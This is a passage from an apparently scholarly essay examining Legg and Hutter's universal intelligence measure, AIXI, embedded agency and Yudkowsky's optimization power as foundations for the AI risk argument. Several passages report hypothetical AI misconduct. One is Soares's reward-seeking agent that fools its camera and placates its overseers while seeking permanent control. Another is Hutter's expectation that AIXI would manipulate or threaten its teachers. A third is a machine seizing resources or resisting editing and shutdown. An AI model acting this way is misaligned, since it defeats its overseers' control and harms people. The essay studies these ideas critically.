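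Less contrived machines also favour some agents over others. Legg and Veness compare machines that resemble different programming languages. A machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly with lists, and one like Prolog to environments with logical rules. A developer who wanted to raise an agent's score would focus on whichever kind of environment had more weight.

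### Machines on which the best agent fails

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of machine can make even AIXI perform badly. AIXI uses the weights as its prior, the probabilities it gives to environments before it has observed anything, and Υ uses them to add up an agent's results across environments. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when both sets of weights come from the same machine. The paper's proofs use a version of Υ in which later rewards count for less.

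Leike and Hutter's first construction is the indifference prior. Suppose an agent lives for $m$ turns and can go left or right on each. They design a machine that reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a list of the turns on which to swap left and right before the action reaches the environment. All possible lists are the same length, so they have equal weight. For every environment that rewards going left on the first turn, an equally weighted one rewards going right. No way of acting can then beat any other, so every agent has the same Υ. Under this prior the growth premise is false, because no machine could outscore a person. The construction is rather artificial, since the machine it uses has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and it stops working if the agent lives longer than $m$ turns.

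The dogmatic prior is more worrying. It starts from any computable policy, meaning any rule for acting that a program could follow, however silly. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. As long as the agent follows the policy, the two produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so nothing AIXI sees can make it doubt that it is in the first environment. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI stays about 99% confident that departing from the policy would end all its reward, and it expects less than 0.01 from any departure. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than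 0.01 from doing so.

Suppose the task is to predict a string of bits, with a reward for each correct prediction, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior also gets a third right, which is worse than guessing at random.

AIXI, built with one machine's prior, can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine's Υ, because some computable policy scores that low and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI copy it. AIXI can also score near the minimum with its prior unchanged, if the measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment that punishes an agent forever for taking AIXI's first action and rewards it forever for taking any other.

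Conversely, for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is some machine on which its Υ is very close to the maximum. On the machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing, AIXI has the highest score and behaves almost exactly like an agent that does nothing, so that agent must score nearly as much. No other agent can do noticeably better on that machine, but the agent that does nothing may still earn little reward.

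Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration, and say that adding an exploration component would help. That may improve the agent, but it doesn't change the measure, whose weights can still be rigged. Legg and Veness had expected very powerful agents to score well on any machine if they could first train on sample environments. But training wouldn't help a dogmatic AIXI, because it would follow its policy during training as well.

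Leike and Hutter conclude that Υ is "entirely subjective". This is a little strong, since the scores are objective once someone has fixed a reference machine. A defender of the risk argument could use the same reference machine in every premise and so avoid equivocating. But the claim that AIs will far outscore people may be true on one reference machine and false on another, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

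### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that only "natural" machines should count, since nobody would choose such perverse ones. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the machine can reorder agents, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity, measured in internal states and symbols. They expected switching between two simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions the option of using the universal machine with the fewest states. That doesn't identify a single machine, because a designer can usually reduce the number of states by adding symbols.

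In 2010, Markus Müller (not the Müller of Müller and Cannon) tried to identify the natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another. He used the length of the translator between two machines to set the probability that one simulates the other, with shorter translators making simulation more likely. One can then imagine moving from machine to machine with these probabilities. If the share of time spent at each machine settled down in the long run, the shares would show which machines are natural, without anyone having to choose. However, no stable set of shares exists.

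Another option is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some agreed machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the agreed machine. Judging by their figures, the requirement also might not exclude a dogmatic machine. It would exclude the indifference machine for a long-lived agent, because one of that machine's translators takes $m$ bits. But with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is short whenever the policy is simple, as the policy of doing nothing is. In 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight.

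Experiments give a little more evidence that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of machine. When Legg and Veness made small changes to their BF machine, such as swapping the order of the observation and the reward on its output tape, the results stayed much the same. BF was also the first and only machine they tried, which gave them hope that it is not a special case. But the variants were all very similar to BF, so they are weak evidence about machines that resemble Lisp or Prolog.

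A defender could avoid choosing one machine by claiming that AI will outscore people on *every* member of some class of simple machines. That claim is more robust but harder to support, and someone would still have to say which machines belong to the class.

### Deep Blue and the weight of simple environments

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the simplicity weights would produce some odd rankings. For example, Legg and Hutter's simple agent that keeps a table of past rewards has a higher Υ than Deep Blue, because it learns a little in almost every environment and Deep Blue can only play chess.

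Legg and Hutter think this is right because they want to measure general intelligence. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't fit the table-learner, whose lead comes from environments that nobody will ever encounter. It is hard to think of anything useful that the table-learner could do in our world.

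Υ gives chess very little weight compared with simpler environments. If the shortest program for chess against a decent opponent were 1,000 bits long, which is only a guess, perfect play would add about $10^{-301}$ to an agent's Υ.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives an illustration in which environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less, of which there can be at most 16, have about 95% of the total weight. On real machines the concentration may be milder, because the number of environments can nearly double with each extra bit while the weight of each one halves. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable BF programs, and almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. By 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them, but a program of that length still has very little room to describe solid objects,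 physical laws and other people.

Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, so on any machine, as Hibbard notes, a finite number of environments determines almost all of the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine Υ almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

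An agent's Υ can therefore be completely unrelated to its ability in our world. Suppose we alter an agent with a very high Υ so that it does nothing whenever its observations look like camera footage of Earth. It is now useless here, but on a simple machine it keeps almost all of its Υ, because no short program produces such footage. An agent that is brilliant on Earth and idle everywhere else would score barely more than one that is always idle. Nobody is likely to build either agent on purpose. An agent that learns well in thousands of small worlds may well have methods that also work in large ones, but that is a guess about real learners and does not follow from the definition.

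Hibbard also questions the use of Occam's razor in Υ. The razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the programs in Υ are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions, which arguably should count for more. Legg and Hutter intended to reward a preference for simple hypotheses, which makes sense for an agent that knows nothing about its environment. But people forecasting what AI will do already know a great deal about the world it will act in.

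The weighting also bears on Legg and Hutter's doubt about whether people would outscore some learning algorithms. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) point out in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that a very simple program does better than the cleverest human in many simple tasks. Adding up results with these weights could therefore rank such programs above us. In one small experiment, people did no better than basic Q-learning.

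### Repairs, and the choices they bring back

A measure can't drop the preference for simplicity and weight all environments equally if the collection is infinite, and Hibbard proved that equal weighting can also fail for a finite one. He considered all the environments of a given size that never return to an earlier state, and weighted them equally. For each one that gives a certain reward for an action at a certain point, there is another that is identical except that it gives a different reward there. Past experience is then no guide to the future, and every agent gets exactly the average reward. A useful measure therefore has to favour some sort of regularity, which someone has to choose.

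Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because numbers describe our physical world well, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few trivial environments from dominating. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it isn't clear where to set the minimum, and that without easy environments the test can't distinguish between weak agents.

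*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a neater way to make the measure reflect knowledge of the world. This version replaces $K(\mu)$ with $K(\mu|D)$, the length of the shortest program for the environment when the program can consult a body of knowledge $D$ that doesn't count toward its length. If $D$ is Wikipedia, the paper's example, a program for chess could look up the rules, so it would be shorter and chess would gain weight. But an environment that always gives the same reward would still be simpler than chess, so it would still have more weight. Giving programs access to $D$ also has the same effect as building $D$ into the reference machine. Choosing $D$ therefore amounts to choosing a reference machine, and Wikipedia is an obvious choice only from a human point of view.

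Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, replaces the simplicity weights altogether. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which are general up to a point but also specialised for certain environments and goals. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a chosen probability distribution over each. Roughly, if $p(\mu)$ is the probability of an environment and $q(g)$ the probability of a goal $g$, it is

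$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} p(\mu)\,q(g)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}.$$

With realistic probabilities, tiny environments no longer dominate the measure, and chess counts only as much as it does in real life. This makes the measure better for predicting what a system can do in our world. But the definition doesn't specify $p$ and $q$, so it is a family of measures, and whoever chooses them decides what counts as intelligence. Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version that adjusts for the computing resources an agent uses. If it simply divides by those resources, a machine that doubles its achievements by using ten times the computing power becomes *less* intelligent, and much of the recent progress in AI would count as a decline.

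Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to get realistic environments without picking them by hand. They observe that on most reference machines, environments containing other agents have a probability of almost zero, so using Υ is like evaluating agents for life on Mars. Leaving out other agents matters because humans seem to stand out in social skill. The researchers cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children were ahead in social cognition. But they also warn against copying the surroundings of human adults or children, because that would give up the aim of a non-human-centred definition and would be useless for evaluating intelligence far beyond the human level.

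Their alternative is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. The procedure draws an environment at random, with simpler ones more likely, and fills it with $m$ agents drawn in the same way. All the agents have the same body, so they differ only in behaviour. At each step every agent may die, with a lower probability the higher its average reward so far, and new random agents replace the dead. Occasionally the environment is replaced while the agents stay, which favours adaptable agents over those suited to a single environment. After many steps the surviving agents should be fairly capable, and a test using these environments would measure how well a new agent performs among them.

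This approach comes closest to keeping human preferences out, since nobody decides in advance what the surviving agents will be good at. But someone must still choose the number of agents, the number of steps, the death rate, how often the environment changes, and reference machines for both the environments and the agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the approach yields infinitely many definitions, that the distribution is uncomputable, and that even computable versions would be impractical. They also remark that some reference machine might produce roughly the same distribution by itself, in which case this repair would also amount to choosing a machine.

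Legg and Veness considered using a complex reference machine that resembles the real world. Υ would then be an agent's score in a kind of simulated reality, where each challenge is as likely as it is in real life. They used a simple machine instead because a realistic one would be far harder to develop.

So every repair brings human choice back, and Hibbard's result on equal weights suggests that any workable measure will need some. This reliance on human choice is a real loss for Legg and Hutter, who based their measure on computation to avoid defining intelligence by the standards of any culture or species. Oldenburg and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that adding up weighted results already assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another.

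The loss matters less for the risk argument, which concerns whether people will keep control of machines in this world, so weights drawn from this world are relevant to it. But it is hard to find weights that suit both the growth and danger premises. A measure weighted by how often people face each kind of task would track whether machines are overtaking us at what we normally do. It would give almost no weight to the rare situations that the danger premise is about, such as a struggle over whether anyone can switch a machine off.

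## Universal intelligence applied to machines that improve themselves

If everyone accepted one reference machine and its weights, the growth premise would be that machines will come to have much more Υ than people, often on the grounds that AI will improve AI. In 2012 Hutter, who had helped to define Υ, thought it plausible that machines could outperform people on an even wider range of problems than people can handle. But he was unsure whether this should be called an explosion, partly because Υ has a maximum. Self-improvement raises a separate difficulty because Υ is a single score for a machine's whole life.

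### Speed

One popular argument for an intelligence explosion is based on computing speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs that run on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter expects physics to prevent infinitely many doublings, but also points out that this would be an explosion of speed, not intelligence. If an agent and everything around it ran twice as fast, nobody inside would notice. If only the agent ran faster, it could think more between observations and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same information by thinking longer.

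Υ does not measure speed, because the environment waits as long as the agent needs. Two programs that always choose the same actions have the same Υ, even if one takes a second to choose and the other takes a century. Faster hardware therefore raises a machine's Υ only if its program uses the extra computation to choose better actions. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider its smaller brain a reason to call it more intelligent than the person.

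Leaving speed out of a definition of intelligence is reasonable, but control depends partly on speed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that a dog would never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thought. The review also warns that a large difference in speed would make an advanced AI very hard to control. A machine with the same Υ as a person could be dangerous if it thought a thousand times faster, and its Υ would not reflect that danger. Hutter describes another threat that doesn't require Υ to rise further. If computers of a fixed efficiency kept spreading and turning more matter into computers, people would soon have to compete with them for resources.

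### A scale with a top

Hutter illustrates the maximum with games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, nothing could be more intelligent than a player who used the perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end takes too much computation, so players can only get closer to it. Similarly, machines can approach AIXI's Υ score without reaching it.

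Hutter says that, at face value, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. It rules out infinite intelligence, but the growth premise is only that machines will go well past people. Whether they can depends on where people are on the scale. If people scored 0.2 and AIXI 0.8, machines could reach nearly four times the human score. If people scored 0.7 instead, no machine could be more than about 14% ahead. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top but can't rule it out.

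Changing the scale can always remove the limit. Suppose the best possible chess program has intelligence 1, and that at time $t$ the best available program has intelligence $I = t$. Progress is steady and stops at 1. If we measure intelligence by $1/(1-I)$ instead, the programs are the same, but one that scored 0.9 now scores 10, one that scored 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to $I$ should make a program only slightly more intelligent.

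A later result gives a better reason to prefer the original scale. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that picks one of several other agents by lottery at the start and then acts as that agent throughout. They prove that Legg and Hutter's framework contains an agent with exactly the same performance, even though agents in that framework are mathematical functions with no internal memory to store the lottery's result. Its Υ is the average of the other agents' scores, weighted by their chances of being picked.

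This gives the gaps between scores a meaning. If one agent scores 0.5 and another 0.9, an agent that scores 0.7 is as good, on average, as a coin flip between them. So Υ is an interval scale, as the growth premise requires. One machine is twice as far above people as another if the second is as good, on average, as a coin flip between the first and a person. The rescaled measure loses this property, because the two agents then score 2 and 10 but the coin flip scores about 3.3 instead of the midpoint, 6.

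But the gaps are differences in expected reward, and equal gaps may have very different consequences. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which of them survives or has power, much as a split second can decide a race. He calls the analogy weak, but the point seems right. Going from 0.700 to 0.701 could matter more than going from 0.2 to 0.4. We therefore can't infer the danger premise from the size of the lead. A defender could drop the words "well past" from the growth premise and claim only that machines will get far enough ahead to win a conflict with people, but Υ doesn't show how far that is.

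### A player outside the game

Under Υ, an agent is like someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can reach into the player's head. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes this comparison for AIXI and calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate. AIXI responds to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the rule by which it responds. The same is true of every agent that Υ scores, because this framework defines an agent as a fixed rule for choosing actions.

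Real machines are programs stored on physical hardware, and other people or machines can copy, inspect, edit or delete them. Universal intelligence leaves this out, which is a serious omission for the danger premise. An environment in Υ can imitate switching the agent off by never giving it any more reward. Editing the agent's code or goals is the other obvious way for people to keep control, but no environment in Υ can do that. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, add that an agent may tend towards very risky behaviour if it doesn't recognise that something outside it might alter its memory.

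Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives an example of a situation that Υ can't represent. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can either take one in the ordinary way or crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and the box has a thermometer that triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Whether the agent can get all ten depends on how much heat its thinking gives off, but in Υ's framework thinking has no physical effects. Soares concludes that Υ is ill-defined wherever the world can't be cleanly divided into an agent and an environment.

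### Why self-improvement does not raise the score

Even with a clean division, Υ doesn't rise when an agent learns. Orseau and Ring write Υ as the value of the agent's policy at the empty history, before anything has happened, so the score already covers everything the agent will go on to do, including whatever it will learn. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 on every turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning only 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 on every turn. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000 turns. A measure that adds up rewards over an agent's whole life counts the second agent's improvement from the start.

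An agent that rewrites its own code also has a single universal intelligence score, Υ, because the original code and all its rewrites together form one rule for choosing actions. The original code determines what new code the agent will write after any given history, and therefore what it will do under the new code.

Suppose there were only two environments, A and B, each with a weight of 1/2. Each lasts four turns, and on each turn the agent presses left or right. Each left press earns 0.25 in A, and each right press earns 0.25 in B. A machine presses left twice and, if this earns nothing, replaces its code with new code that presses right. It earns 1 in A and 0.5 in B, so its score is 0.75. This score is the same before and after the machine replaces its code.

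The machine's new code could take different forms. It might be a "fixed program" that always presses right. Or it might be a "quick learner" that presses left if it knows nothing and otherwise presses whichever button it has reason to think pays. With the machine's memory of two failures, both would press right on turns three and four. But they get different scores if someone starts them from the beginning as new agents:

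| Program | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fixed program | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Quick learner | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

One way to make sense of growth is therefore to score each successor as a new agent and compare the scores. By this standard the machine improved itself if it wrote the quick learner and got worse if it wrote the fixed program, even though its behaviour in B was the same either way. Adapting well to one environment can lower a machine's Υ. The quick learner has the highest score any program could get here, because no agent can know on the first turn which button gives a reward, so further rewriting could not raise the score.

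The other way is to score the agent by its expected future reward, given its history. Orseau and Ring's formula for Υ gives this value after any history. But in the example it falls from 0.75 to 0.5 after two turns in B, because half of the available reward has gone. As a share of the reward still available, it rises from 75% to 100%, which looks more like improvement. But luck can also raise this share. For a program that always presses left, the expected share is 50% at the start and 100% after one turn in A, although the program hasn't changed.

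One advantage of conditioning on history is that a long record of events on Earth would rule out most of the tiny environments that otherwise dominate Υ. The remaining weights would still depend on the reference machine, and a fair comparison between the person and the machine would require giving both the same record.

Comparing successors fits the growth premise better, since Good's argument was about machines that design other machines. It also avoids an odd result. A simple program might, over ten years, rewrite itself into something far more capable than any person. If it could do this in most environments and still have most of the reward ahead of it, it would have a very high Υ on its first day, when people could still easily delete it. The growth premise would then be true of the program from the start, even though the danger premise would be false of it for years.

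### Agents with goals of their own

Υ also measures success by reward from the environment, which is a problem for the orthogonality thesis. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent instead, but rejected this because it would limit each agent to one goal.

A paperclip maximiser in the two environments above may work out at once which button gives reward, but it has no reason to press it, because its goal is paperclips, not reward. If it presses at random, it will score 0.5, the same as a program that can't learn anything. It would do well in environments that happen to reward things it would do anyway, such as gathering resources. Otherwise its Υ will be low, however capable it is. So Υ might not record the growth of a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a dangerous AI.

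An agent with nearly the highest possible Υ must do what earns reward in nearly all heavily weighted environments. Its goal must therefore be reward, or something that almost always coincides with reward. So the orthogonality thesis is false if "intelligence" means Υ and "final goal" means what the agent itself pursues.

Reward is not a decent goal. Soares describes an agent that gets reward when its camera shows smiling human faces. If its Υ is high, it will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If people hand out the reward and punish interference with it, the agent may keep them happy while it looks for a way to take permanent control. Hutter expects that AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, but probably wouldn't drug itself, because an early death would deprive it of later reward.

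A defender of the risk argument could therefore replace the orthogonality thesis with the claim that machines with high Υ seek reward and will take control of its source if they can. This new argument may well be sound for some machines, but it doesn't apply to paperclip maximisers.

Another option is to define a machine's goal as whatever its designers attach the reward to. The orthogonality thesis is then almost trivially true, since designers can attach reward to anything a program can detect. But this definition describes what the designers want, which can be very different from what the machine will do, as Soares's example shows.

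A more promising repair is to score a design rather than an individual machine. If engineers can build the same system with different goals, the Υ of the reward-seeking version could serve as a measure of ability for all the others, including the paperclip maximiser. Orthogonality then becomes the claim that changing the goal leaves the ability intact. This is plausible for a system that keeps its goal in a separate component, but much less clear for one whose goals and abilities developed together, as they did in humans.

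One could also score each agent by its own goal. Soares shows that this would be hard even for a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. The score would be the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But environments in Υ are arbitrary programs, so computing the score would require finding the atoms in a program that may represent the world in different terms. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem.

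Hutter has another reason to doubt that the goals of advanced machines would be arbitrary. In a society of many competing machines, those with the goal of acquiring resources would tend to get more of them and spread, until most of the population had this goal. Selection would cause this, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. It also suggests that goals could end up much the same whatever people originally chose.

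### Putting the agent inside the world

Several researchers have tried to replace the agent that stands outside its environment with one that is part of it. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) takes a small step in this direction with "extended environments", which can run a copy of the agent to find out what it would do. In one of them, a button is present on a quarter of the turns, and pressing it earns 1 point. On the other turns, the environment simulates the agent as if there were a button, then deducts a point if the agent would press it and awards a point if it wouldn't. An agent that always presses loses half a point per turn on average, and one that never presses gains half a point. Four standard learning algorithms each lost between about 0.24 and 0.50 points per turn.

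This work yields a score, Υ<sub>ext</sub>, which applies Legg and Hutter's formula to the larger set of environments. It can distinguish between agents that behave identically in every situation they reach but would behave differently in others. This matters for control because developers can also copy an AI and test what it would do. But the environments still can't change the agent, and the score has all the same problems with the weights as Legg and Hutter's measure.

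Orseau and Ring go much further. In their framework the environment stores the agent's code, can modify it, and also does the agent's computing. At each step the world produces a new version of the agent, and $\pi_t$ is the version at time $t$. The value of the future after a given sequence of versions is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

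Here $\rho$ is the probability that the world produces a particular version next, $u$ is a utility from 0 to 1 chosen by the scorer, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. An initial program's score is the value of everything that follows from putting it into the world. The program's length is limited at the start, but it may grow later. There is no separate reward channel for it to seize.

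Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called a "heart", and its utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Other patterns may drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest.

This score applies to a machine that others can alter or destroy, which is the kind of machine the danger premise is about. But the score is assigned to the initial program, so later self-improvement doesn't raise it. It also depends on one chosen utility, so a high score need not indicate general ability. If that utility rewards survival, a simple pattern could score highly because nothing happens to hit it for a very long time. Legg and Hutter noticed the same problem in tests of animals, where using survival as the measure of success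 might make bacteria the most intelligent life on Earth.

The other gap is $\rho$, which describes how the whole world works. Orseau and Ring admit they "greatly lack insight" into it, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the framework has no equations for calculating it from observations. Soares objects that $\rho$ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the framework doesn't explain how an agent inside the world could learn about that world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

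A machine in such a world also has to decide whether to trust its own future versions. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a problem that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found in a model based on formal logic. A machine that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the world may put off an important task forever, because each version can rely on a later one to do it.

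*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists trust in successors as one of four groups of unsolved problems. It describes embedded agents as smaller than their environment, made of the same kind of parts, able to reason about and improve themselves, and without well-defined channels for input and output. Such an agent may want a more intelligent successor but needs some assurance that the successor will keep its goals. A machine that could raise its successors' Υ might therefore decline to do so, which would slow the growth the risk argument predicts. The paper is an informal survey of obstacles and doesn't propose a score.

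Recent work has focused on defining ideal embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even an environment where the reward simply copies the action. They don't know whether this would happen when the agent picks its own actions. They prefer "reflective" AIXI, which can consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, so they say it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

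*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses an environment that can run any program, including the agent. This environment is also the reference machine, so specifying the environment also specifies the machine. The paper describes an agent's capabilities by the algorithmic complexity of its behaviour, which differs from success because random behaviour is also complex.

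Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, define agents that hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can treat what it does as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate. Each would gain by defecting, whatever the other did, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Defecting is the rational choice in classical game theory, but an embedded agent cooperates because it expects its copy to choose as it does. Meulemans and colleagues also define embedded equilibria, the stable patterns of behaviour that such agents settle into. They offer their ideal agents as a possible gold standard for learning among many agents, rather than as a scale for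 ranking real ones. Their result suggests that many copies of one AI might work together better than people would expect from one copy's Υ.

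## Cross-domain optimization power

Optimization power scores each agent by its own preferences, whereas universal intelligence scores every agent by the reward its environment gives and so can give a low score to a capable agent that wants something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded MIRI, proposed optimization power as part of a definition of intelligence. Several versions of the risk argument use that definition both to argue that AI's intelligence will grow and to argue that AI will be dangerous. This is the most direct attempt to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument.

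### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from all the outcomes that could have happened, ranked by the agent's preferences. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved and divides by the total. The result is the chance that a random selection would have done as well. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the optimization power in bits:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in X : y \succeq x\}|}{|X|}$$

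Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes, $x$ is the outcome achieved, and $y \succeq x$ means that the agent likes $y$ at least as much as $x$.

Suppose there are a million possible designs for an antenna, and an engineer wants the one with the best reception. Finding the best design scores $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. Finding the 250th best scores about 12 bits, because one design in 4,000 is at least that good. Each extra bit means that half as many designs are at least as good as the one found.

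Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a vehicle, so its designers hit a tiny target. A few arrangements would make a faster or safer car, so the Corolla is highly optimized but not optimal. The same idea covers planning, because the search space can consist of possible futures or possible designs, as Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* notes.

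Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires more than optimization power alone. Deep Blue could steer a chessboard towards a win, but it lacked breadth across domains because it could do nothing else. Breadth also distinguishes people from bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, since a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Efficiency distinguishes people from natural selection, which has hit extraordinarily small targets but took billions of years to do so. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

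### One definition for the whole argument

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, colleagues of Yudkowsky's, adopted this definition in a 2012 survey of the case for an intelligence explosion. They argued that the human capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization is not a natural ceiling, because machines can have more computing power, communicate faster internally, and copy and edit themselves. They added that if machines surpass humanity in this capacity, we could end up like the apes who watched humans take over the planet. They therefore used the same definition of intelligence in both the growth premise and the danger premise.

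In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky adds that AI designs form a search space like any other, so a better optimizer should find better designs for its successor. The outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Progress compounds like a nuclear chain reaction if that return is large enough, and otherwise dies out. An AI that grew quickly enough would leave people little time to react, so strategies that rely on restraining or punishing it would probably fail. It could harm people without hating them, since matter and energy are useful for almost any goal and people are made of matter.

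The orthogonality thesis fits this definition better than it fits universal intelligence, because the count takes the agent's preferences as given. Yudkowsky supports the thesis with the example of a system that can answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to the most paperclips. Connecting its answers to something that carries out those actions produces a paperclip maximiser, and better answers make the maximiser more powerful.

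An agent's preferences can limit its score. An AI that cares only that a particular coin doesn't land heads can't score much more than 1 bit, because half of all tosses would satisfy it anyway. It might still seize a continent's resources to ensure that nobody ever tosses the coin. So a system can be dangerous even with a tiny score on its final goal. One could instead score it on intermediate achievements, such as acquiring energy. Yudkowsky notes that an observer could recognise brilliant power cables in an alien machine without knowing what the electricity was for. But this measures the agent against a ranking the observer has supplied.

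### Outcomes and baselines

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the score depends on how one measures the space of outcomes. The choice of measure makes a large difference even in a simple case. Suppose a thief opens a safe with 1,048,576 possible combinations, one of which works. The thief cares only about getting it open.

| What counts as an outcome | Baseline | Chance of doing as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
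| The combination entered | All equally likely | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| The combination, plus which of 1,000 positions an open door stops at | All equally likely | about 1 in 1,050 | 10 bits |
| Whether the door is open or shut | Both equally likely | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| The combination entered | As often as people choose each one | 1 in 500, if it is a popular birthday | 9 bits |

The thief does the same thing in every row. The second row adds a detail that the thief doesn't care about, and the score halves. For most real outcomes there is no list of combinations to count, so someone has to decide how to divide the possibilities and how likely each would be without the agent.

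Later writers have tried to make that decision explicit. Alex Altair discussed mathematical versions of the measure in 2012. In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel compared several, using a default probability distribution that can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. This is a more natural baseline than treating all outcomes as equally likely, but it makes the score depend on the agent's starting position. An heir who would become rich by doing nothing scores almost zero for becoming rich, while a poor person with the same skills could score 20 bits.

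Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in 2012, that bits measure how rare a result is, not how much better it is. An AI's solution might be thousands of bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, which would be no reason to fear the AI.

Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of a program that must output ten million binary digits, all the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code would do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is far harder but scores less, because many more outputs qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone guessing blindly, and that it looks easy to us because we see at once that a short program solves it. One could instead ask how hard it is to find a *program* that does the task. This is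 a good answer, but how early a program turns up in a search depends on the language in which programs are written, so the measure would again depend on the choice of a reference machine.

### What the agent wants

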